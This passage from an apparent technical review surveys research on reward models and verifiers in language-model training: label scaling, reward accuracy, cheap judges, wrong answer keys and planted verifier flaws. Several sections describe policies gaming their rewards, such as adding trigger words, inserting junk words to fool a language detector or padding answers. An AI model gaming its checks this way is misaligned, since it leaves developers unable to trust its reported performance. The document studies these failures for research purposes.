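The part with $K$ comes from a standard inequality. If the KL divergence of one distribution from another is at most $K$, the average of any quantity $f$ under the first is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the second. Let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen answer's reward above the mean, for some positive $t$. The uninformed policy picks answers without regard to reward, so its average of $e^f$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. This gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing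 the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The part with $M$ comes from counting answers. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others. Only about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, so the policy can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ random draws. The best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows, averaging $1.5\sigma$ above the mean for 10 draws, $2.5\sigma$ for 100 and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000.

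Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. The developer first uses the $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives a complete ranking. The developer then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers at random and chooses the highest-ranked one, which stays within the KL budget. When $M$ and $K$ are large, the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$. If the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, the developer can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks towards zero as $M$ grows.

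Suppose a developer increases the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000, with a KL budget too large to limit the gain. $\log M$ rises from 8.0 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.83 to 3.55. If we ignore the constants, a hundred times as many labels therefore increase the gain by about 25%. But the constants can matter a good deal. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, the upper bound rises by about 45%. With a KL budget of 4, the bound doesn't rise at all.

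To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to select one of up to 8,192 prepared answers. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score, then fitted several curves to these peaks. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve explains for three sets of proxies.

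| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for the smallest proxy, although the larger proxies with exact labels favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The difference matters mainly for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 labels to 30 million would add as much as going from 3,000 to 300,000 did if growth follows $\log M$, and about 83% as much if it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$.

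The curve kept its shape even though the noisy labels disagreed with the gold ranking on 33.6% of pairs. By the worst-case formula for random flips in the label experiments, labels this noisy are worth about a ninth as many clean ones. Dividing $M = 300{,}000$ by nine lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 9%, which helps explain why the noise didn't change the curve's shape. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors that follow a rule.

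One weakness of the experiment is that it increased $M$ by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain may come from the wider range of prompts as much as from the larger number of labels, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

A developer also can't use the formula to tell exactly when the KL budget becomes the limit. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers uses a KL of about 8, and $\log M$ passes 8 at about 3,000 labels. Without constants, the formula predicts no gain from further labels, but the measured gains kept following the curve up to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues selected answers, or reweighted them by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rather than training a policy. Reaching the peaks they report also requires knowing when to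 stop, which a developer without a gold model has to guess.

### Where more accuracy stops helping

More labels usually make a reward model more accurate, but the added accuracy is useful only if it improves the policy. In *It Takes Two* (2024), Lu, Shen and colleagues trained ten reward models and ten starting policies from Llama 2 7B on different amounts of data. They ran RL on each pairing and had GPT-4 grade the resulting answers to StackExchange questions. Better reward models and better starting policies generally gave better results, but above a certain quality, improving either one further made no difference.

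To see why, Lu and colleagues asked people to compare answers from two of the policies. Their best reward model disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs, although it had done well on the usual test data. Part of this is ordinary disagreement, since two human raters commonly differ on at least a quarter of such pairs. But when the researchers dropped the prompts that produced these conflicts and repeated the RL, the policy improved, so at least some of the conflicts had made the policy worse.

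In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and their accuracy ranged from 44% to 77% depending on the task and how long they were trained. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model whose accuracy was somewhere in the middle of the range for that task.

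The evidence for this paradox is weak. The models that graded the policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as accurate as the best reward models tested, so their grades can't reliably show which of two good policies is better. Chen and colleagues also searched for the highest point across many combinations of reward model and training length. Most of these combinations lie in the middle, so the highest point would often fall there by chance alone.

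Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a more systematic design in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

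The rank correlation between proxy accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the more accurate proxy always produced the better policy and 0 would mean no relationship. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though "moderate" seems fairer. They also found proxies with similar accuracy whose policies differed considerably. With one gold model, quality hardly fell however hard they optimised, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

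They also found that the choice of test answers matters. The most useful test pairs compare a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-$n$, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. This makes sense because PPO changes the policy more, so most of its answers are already good and the reward model has to distinguish between them. A test made up of easy pairs can miss the errors that matter late in training.

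The broadest comparison, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), used models closer to those used in practice. It introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. When 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, the results correlated strongly with their benchmark scores (0.87).

In RL, by contrast, a higher benchmark score for the reward model helped only up to a point. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, while a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies close to the DPO result.

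Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse still. The policy improved much less when the reward model came from a different line of models, such as a Llama Instruct reward model used to train a Tulu policy. It also improved less when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

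The flat stretch may partly reflect their choice to report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline from overoptimization. A developer with no reliable test for the quality in question can't choose checkpoints this way, so an inaccurate reward model may do more harm. The range also stops well short of the best reward models, since the strongest Skywork model from the label-curation experiments scores 84.1 on the same benchmark.

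### The spread of the scores

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. They prove that, in the limit of small training steps, the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers. If the variance falls to an eighth, this lower bound doubles. They show that a small variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly later. The bound holds regardless of the reward model's accuracy.

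They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. A sixth reward model ranked all answers exactly as the ground truth did, but its scores were much closer together. The table shows three of the proxies, the model with compressed scores and the ground truth, with all scores on a common scale.

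| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

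The compressed model never ranked a pair wrongly, but the policy learned from it much more slowly than from less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one proxy even improved the true score faster than training on the true score itself. Across the six reward models, the early gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. Six models is a small sample, and the deliberately compressed one lowers the correlation for accuracy.

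Faster early improvement doesn't guarantee a better final policy. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the true score levelled off sooner with a proxy than with the ground truth, and could even fall. They also tried four public reward models on several policies. The one with the largest variance always produced the biggest rise in its own score, but true quality didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. A reward model needs enough variance to move the policy and enough accuracy to move it in the right direction, and accuracy matters more as training goes on.

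The table also suggests why benchmark scores can mislead. The proxy trained on UltraFeedback answers had the highest accuracy of the three on those answers and the lowest on the policy's own. Training against reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. A public benchmark, whose answers come from many different models, would have ranked this proxy first. This could also explain the conflicts that Lu and colleagues found and the poor results when Malik and colleagues paired a policy with a reward model from another line.

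### Larger reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia. The team found that a better reward model can still make a clear difference. In one experiment, they trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe.

The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of helpfulness in open-ended tasks, when the scoring adjusted for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than the smallest one, a difference of only about one problem in 30. On code, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

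Training against the smallest reward model led to a familiar failure, in which the policy's answers grew longer and its ArenaHard score depended heavily on whether the scoring adjusted for style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer lengths stayed much more stable. The smaller reward models also gave noisier scores, so Wang and colleagues had to add a KL penalty and rescale the rewards to keep training stable, neither of which was necessary with the larger models.

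This fits Gao and colleagues' curves, in which larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In line with the other studies, Wang and colleagues found that resistance to exploitation mattered more than the score on the original RewardBench. A higher score didn't always mean a better policy, perhaps because good reward models already score above 90 there. A larger reward model may therefore be worth using even when its benchmark score is barely better, especially in a long training run or when the developer has no independent test for choosing a checkpoint.

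### Rubrics and cheap judges

When the reward comes from a rubric, the developer pays for a judging model to grade every answer the policy writes, so a cheap judge can save a lot of money. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues tested how using one affects quality. All four authors list an affiliation with Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts and so has an interest in showing that training on rubrics works. The experiment used the mistakes that real judges make rather than errors planted in a verifier.

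They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using rubrics for medical questions from HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on legal and financial questions from PRBench. They screened 52 candidate judges and chose twelve. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were "golden" judges that graded the trained policies but supplied no training rewards.

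The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions. Agreement is the $F_1$ score, which combines the judge's precision (the share of criteria it marked as met that the golden judges also marked as met) and its recall (the share of criteria the golden judges marked as met that it also marked as met). A policy score of 1 would mean a perfect answer to every question.

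| Judge used in training | Agreement with golden judges | Policy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Apart from Qwen3 8B, judges with better agreement tended to train better policies, but the two rankings were far from identical. Gemma 4 26B did as well as its larger relative and better than the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Across all three subjects, it came within one point on average of the best judge tested and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper rule for picking a judge lost 2.7 points on average and achieved less than half of the possible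 improvement on the mixed medical questions.

Qwen3 8B agreed with the golden judges exactly as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but every policy it trained ended up worse than before training. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.15 to 0.09 and the smallest from 0.08 to 0.06. Since this happened with all three sizes, a model's leniency towards its own answers can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues didn't find the cause. They recorded that Qwen3 8B returned no verdict on 8% of criteria in the screening test, more than any other judge they chose, but they didn't test whether this affected training.

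As a judge, LFM2 24B was close to guessing, with 52% accuracy on single criteria, yet the largest policy still improved when trained with it. The smallest policy collapsed, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. The effect of an inaccurate judge therefore also depends on the policy being trained.

Agreement on single criteria also ignores their weights, as in the earlier example of the drug and the dose. Plesner and colleagues measured this agreement on a fixed set of answers before training, so the figures don't show how well the judges graded the answers the model produced during training.

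The claim that cheap judges are good enough has several other limits. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B as their recommended judge after seeing the results, so another developer would have to test that choice again. Because they didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, differences of a few points may be due to chance. They also didn't train a policy with a golden judge, so "near the best" means near the best of the judges they tried, and a policy trained with Claude Opus 4.6 might have done better.

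The golden judges may share the cheap judges' biases, since all of them are language models, and averaging three judges can't remove a preference that all three have. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of a few percent. On the legal and financial questions, the policies' answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed, whichever judge supplied the reward. In one finance run, the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 9% to 96%. Plesner and colleagues didn't establish whether the added text was useful or only raised the scores. If the golden judges also favour length, the policy scores would be too high, and judges that share this preference would look better than they should in the comparison.

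## Experiments with wrong answer keys and faulty verifiers

Researchers disagree about how many grading errors RLVR can tolerate. Some have reported that a model can improve at mathematics almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, while others have found that wrong answer keys cause a loss of about ten points. Errors that change each time a question comes up usually do little harm until they are very common, but errors that stay the same can do much more. However, the one careful study of real, weak test suites found hardly any harm.

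### Gains from rewards without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with several deliberately poor rewards. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer key | 29.1 |
| Key made up of wrong answers | 24.1 |
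| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have another source. Shao and colleagues traced it to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose an answer's advantage is equally likely to be $+a$ or $-a$, and let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Averaged over the two signs, the clipped objective for that token is

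$$-\frac{a}{2}\,\big|\rho - \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big|$$

This is zero while $\rho$ stays within the limits and negative outside them, so training pulls the token back towards the limits. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that already had a probability above 0.83 can't rise by 20%, so it can only cross the limits by falling, and any pull on it is upwards. A rare token can cross them in either direction. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already likely to write.

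Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python-like code to solve problems, without running it, and its answers tend to be more accurate when they include such code. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of these answers from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards. Shao and colleagues don't claim that random rewards teach mathematics, and the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends them as a control to show how much of a reported gain occurs without correct feedback.

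Leaked test questions may account for part of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by repeating the experiments with random and inverted rewards. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, completed the text word for word and gave the right answer, while Llama-3.1-8B failed. But leakage can't be the whole explanation, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also found gains from spurious rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

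Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official figures and standardised tests, and found discrepancies. If the starting score is too low, part of the gain may come only from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form.

### Marks flipped for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers to each. They used a working answer checker but flipped its marks on all four answers to randomly chosen questions. The model's best MATH-500 score was 75.85% without flips and 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. At 50%, training collapsed. This agrees with the theory of inverted groups, in which the average update shrinks but keeps its direction until half the groups are inverted.

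Most of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer and put it in the required box, so the result doesn't necessarily show that a very bad verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one. The model's starting score of only 5% can't reflect its mathematical ability, since in the experiments with wrong reasoning traces, a much smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 53% on MATH before any fine-tuning.

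Another of Lv and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each use of one of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, and never checked the answer. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept going back over finished reasoning until it ran out of space. Training with the correct checker scored only 5.6 points higher than that peak, and flipping 40% of the marks lost 3.8 points. By this measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the checker's contribution.

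Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with correct marks, and it tolerated flipped marks less well. Lv and colleagues conclude that tolerance to noise depends on reasoning skills from pretraining. They saw a similar pattern with reward models on open-ended questions. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model was only slightly better than the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but much better than the one trained with a 65% accurate model.

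### Wrong answers that turned out to be right

The wrong answer key in Shao and colleagues' experiment consisted of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given to problems in a public collection and that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not recognise a correct answer written in different notation.

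To clean the set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. They then used a symbolic checker and a judging model to find supposedly wrong answers that matched a listed answer. They removed these problems, 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769. A manual check of 100 of the judging model's decisions found no mistakes. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, but this would only have led them to remove more problems than necessary, not to leave right answers in the set.

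They then trained the same model with GRPO on the cleaned wrong key and on a correct one. Scores with the wrong key were lower by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of mathematics competitions. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was 5 points.

This corrects the size of the loss, but part of the original observation still holds. Even the model trained entirely on wrong answers did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt. Rewarding the format alone worked at least as well, so the improvement didn't depend on the content of the answer key. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, so it had become worse at finding alternative answers.

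The wrong answers were especially harmful because they were the model's own mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong key entry affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it, and here the model could do so easily. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one. Its output also became less varied, which made it less likely to come across the right solution.

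Zhu and Kang also tried an answer key of random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This is surprising, because few rollouts should match a random number, and a group without a match provides no signal. One possible reason is that a rare match has a large effect. When only one answer in a group of 16 is accepted, its advantage is 3.9, so the update strongly favours a solution that matched the key by luck.

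The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend across higher levels is clear, but the loss at 10% is small enough that it could be due to chance, and "destructive" is a strong word for it. Models trained with more errors also wrote shorter answers. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with a clean key to 932 with an entirely wrong one.

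### Human errors in a database task

Zhu and Kang also studied accidental human errors in BIRD, a public dataset. Each item pairs a question about a database with a reference SQL query that should answer it. During RL, the verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. If the reference query is wrong, the verifier usually rejects a correct query from the model.

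Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 training items and corrected 372 (62%). Zhu, Kang or a colleague proposed each correction, and a second person checked it. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions of the sample. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. To keep faulty test items from distorting the comparison, Zhu and Kang used a test set that another group had corrected and that they had inspected themselves.

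This is probably the most direct evidence that errors in an answer key can limit RL. The questions came from the same sample, the training method didn't change, and the errors were natural. But the training set was small, and each model trained on the same wrong entries ten times. The 62% error rate was also extreme, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain by correcting a dataset in which 5% of the entries are wrong.

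### Noise in rewards for code

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time training returned to a problem, which made the noise easier to average out. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three unit tests, and measured the share of tests it passed on 90 other problems. Without noise, this score rose from 48.7% to a peak of 90.0%. The next table shows how the peak changed when they inverted all the test results in a group of rollouts, with three to six training runs at each noise level.

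| Groups inverted | Change in peak score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −1.2 | −5.9 to +3.5 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Peak scores can overstate how well a noisy run did, because they ignore any later decline. Plesner and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores from two fixed checkpoints late in training. By this measure, 20% noise still lowered the score by less than one point, with an interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and 30% noise lowered it by about 2 points. The intervals are too wide to prove that 20% noise is harmless. They also reflect only the variation between training runs, not how results would vary with a different set of 90 problems.

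At 40% noise, the share of problems the model solved completely on the first attempt fell from 81% to 76%, but the share solved with 16 attempts stayed at 89%. The noise had mainly made the model less reliable on problems it could still solve. Even at 50% noise, the model scored about 60%, well above its starting point. The format penalty, which the noise didn't affect, may explain part of this gain.

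In other runs, Plesner and colleagues inverted the result of one test for every rollout in a group, all the test results for single rollouts, or each result separately. The table gives peak scores when 10% of the results were wrong. GLM4 9B is an open model from a different Chinese developer.

| What gets inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (correct results) | 90.0% | 90.5% |
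| Every result in a group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test for all rollouts | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests of one rollout | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Each result separately | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors that affected all rollouts in a group in the same way lowered scores by less than 1.5 points, while errors in individual rollouts lowered them by 3 to 5. This is probably because GRPO learns from the differences between rollouts. If a test fails for all of them, the other two tests can still separate good programs from bad ones, but an error in a single rollout can rank a bad program above a good one. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, and flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping them for single answers would only slow training. Most settings in the table had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

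Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judging models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1%, three points below the clean run. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the ratings it received from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They trained only one policy with each judge, so those wrong acceptances may not explain the difference, though the pattern is consistent with overoptimization.

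Other tests of random noise disagree about whether longer training makes up for it. Rad and colleagues found that a small Qwen model learned to program when Youden's index was positive and got worse when it was negative, as their theory predicts. The theory also implies that enough training should close the remaining gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap persisted when it increased compute by sampling more rollouts per question.

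### Rules planted in a verifier

Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding simple faulty rules to a perfect checker. They used arithmetic problems with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which both improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90% with the perfect checker.

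| Planted rule | Error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject right answers that use a common formula marker | False negatives | Delay |
| Reject every answer in English | False negatives | Longer delay |
| Accept wrong answers close to the right number | False positives | Plateau |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | False positives | Plateau |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | False positives | Collapse to near zero |

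In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it improves but stops too early. In a collapse, it loses the ability it had.

False negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models could change their answers to avoid them. When the verifier rejected a formula marker, the model stopped using it and then learned arithmetic normally. The verifier that rejected English initially rejected nearly every right answer, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Models can't always avoid false negatives this way. If a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, the model gets no useful signal on that subject.

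The two trigger words show how false positives affect training. At the start, an ordinary answer earned a reward about 20% of the time, while an answer with the trigger word always earned one. Training therefore made the trigger word more common, whichever word it was. The models also adopted the style of writing that went with the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers.

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model began its answer with it and then worked through the sum correctly. This training didn't harm its arithmetic, but learning stopped once every answer contained the word, because every answer then got the same reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. This almost never gave the right answer, whereas the method it used before training sometimes did. For the problem above,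 the model gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They take all the outputs $S_t$ that contain a trigger $t$ and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

In a group of two right and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. $C$ is −1 if the trigger appears only in the two wrong answers, and 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer. When a model was trained with each of many three-token phrases as the trigger, the result depended on $C$ and on how common the phrase was before training.

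| Trigger before training | Goes with right answers | Goes with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Spreads, then plateau | Fades, with little effect |

A rare phrase that correlates with right answers becomes more common because correct rewards already reinforce those answers, while one that correlates with wrong answers tends to disappear before it can improve the policy.

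The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. The rule that accepted near misses allowed errors in both directions. In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range to cover only answers that were too high or only answers that were too low. The new rule accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but did more harm, particularly to OLMo. The correct answer is in the middle of the two-sided range, but the one-sided range probably trained the model to overshoot or undershoot.

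The experiments used small models, a single task and invented rules. A real verifier rarely accepts every answer that contains a particular word, although judging models can have similar weaknesses. The results show what a fixed error can do, but they don't measure how often real errors have the same effect.

### Weak tests in a real programming set

Zhang tested a naturally occurring version of these false positives. Each MBPP problem comes with about three unit tests, and the MBPP+ project added about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests, keeping everything else the same, including the 250 training problems. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin before collecting the data so that the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

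The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. On 292 new problems, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher. That interval is well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance, and two other small models also stayed within the margin.

The weak tests had still rewarded many faulty programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in training but failed the added tests, and 47.6% of them were truly wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of problems such as a faulty added test, an invalid input or a time limit. In the first version of the audit, the share of truly wrong programs was 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the added tests.

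Training doesn't seem to have taught the models these errors. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was about the same at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Sixteen samples per problem from the untrained model predicted where the false positives would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In the problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a single program that earned the reward.

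The small difference is only weak evidence that weak tests do little harm, because neither reward improved the models much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain. The stronger tests were also imperfect, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak verifier compares with a perfect one.

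Training on the weaker tests may have hurt performance on the problems where it should hurt most. On 47 new MBPP problems whose original tests had accepted wrong programs, the models trained on the stronger tests did 1.6 points better. On the other 81 problems, the difference was 0.03 points. Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, the result depended heavily on a few problems, and the other two models didn't clearly reproduce it.

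### Why the results differ

The effect of verifier errors depends partly on whether they average out. Suppose a policy sees each question ten times and the verifier inverts 20% of its marks. If the errors are independent each time, only about 0.6% of questions get more wrong marks than right ones, compared with 20% if the verifier misjudges the same questions every time. Zhu and Kang make this objection to Lv and colleagues, because most answer checkers follow fixed rules and will repeat a mistake.

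Zhang's errors did little harm even though they were also fixed, probably because they came from weak tests rather than wrong keys. A weak test suite rewards some wrong programs but still rewards the right ones, so it reduces the contrast between them without reversing it. A wrong key entry rewards only a wrong answer, which makes Youden's index negative on that question.

The policy also has to be able to exploit the same error on many problems. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one word earned a reward on every question, so a policy that learned to use it on one question could use it on all the others. The weak MBPP tests each missed a different fault, so a model would have to learn a separate faulty program for each problem.

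The same error can be beneficial or harmful depending on what the base model already does. Writing code without running it raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores in the experiments with random rewards, because this habit was associated with right answers in that model. The same habit was associated with wrong answers in the models trained with the "python" trigger, and it ruined their arithmetic. The reward did not depend on whether the code was correct in either case. A result from a single family of models is therefore weak evidence about how well RL tolerates errors in general.

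The effects of model size and training length are less clear. Zhang tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found no growth in wrongly rewarded programs over a longer run of 800 steps. But in Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so a short run isn't always safe. Wrong SQL queries harmed even a model with 685 billion parameters. A larger model might also find flaws in a test suite that a small one would miss, but none of these experiments tested that.

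### Correcting for a faulty verifier

If a developer knows how often the verifier is wrong, it may be possible to adjust the rewards instead of fixing the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways of doing this. Let $e$ be the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate. A backward correction replaces each score $r$ with

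$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - e - f}$$

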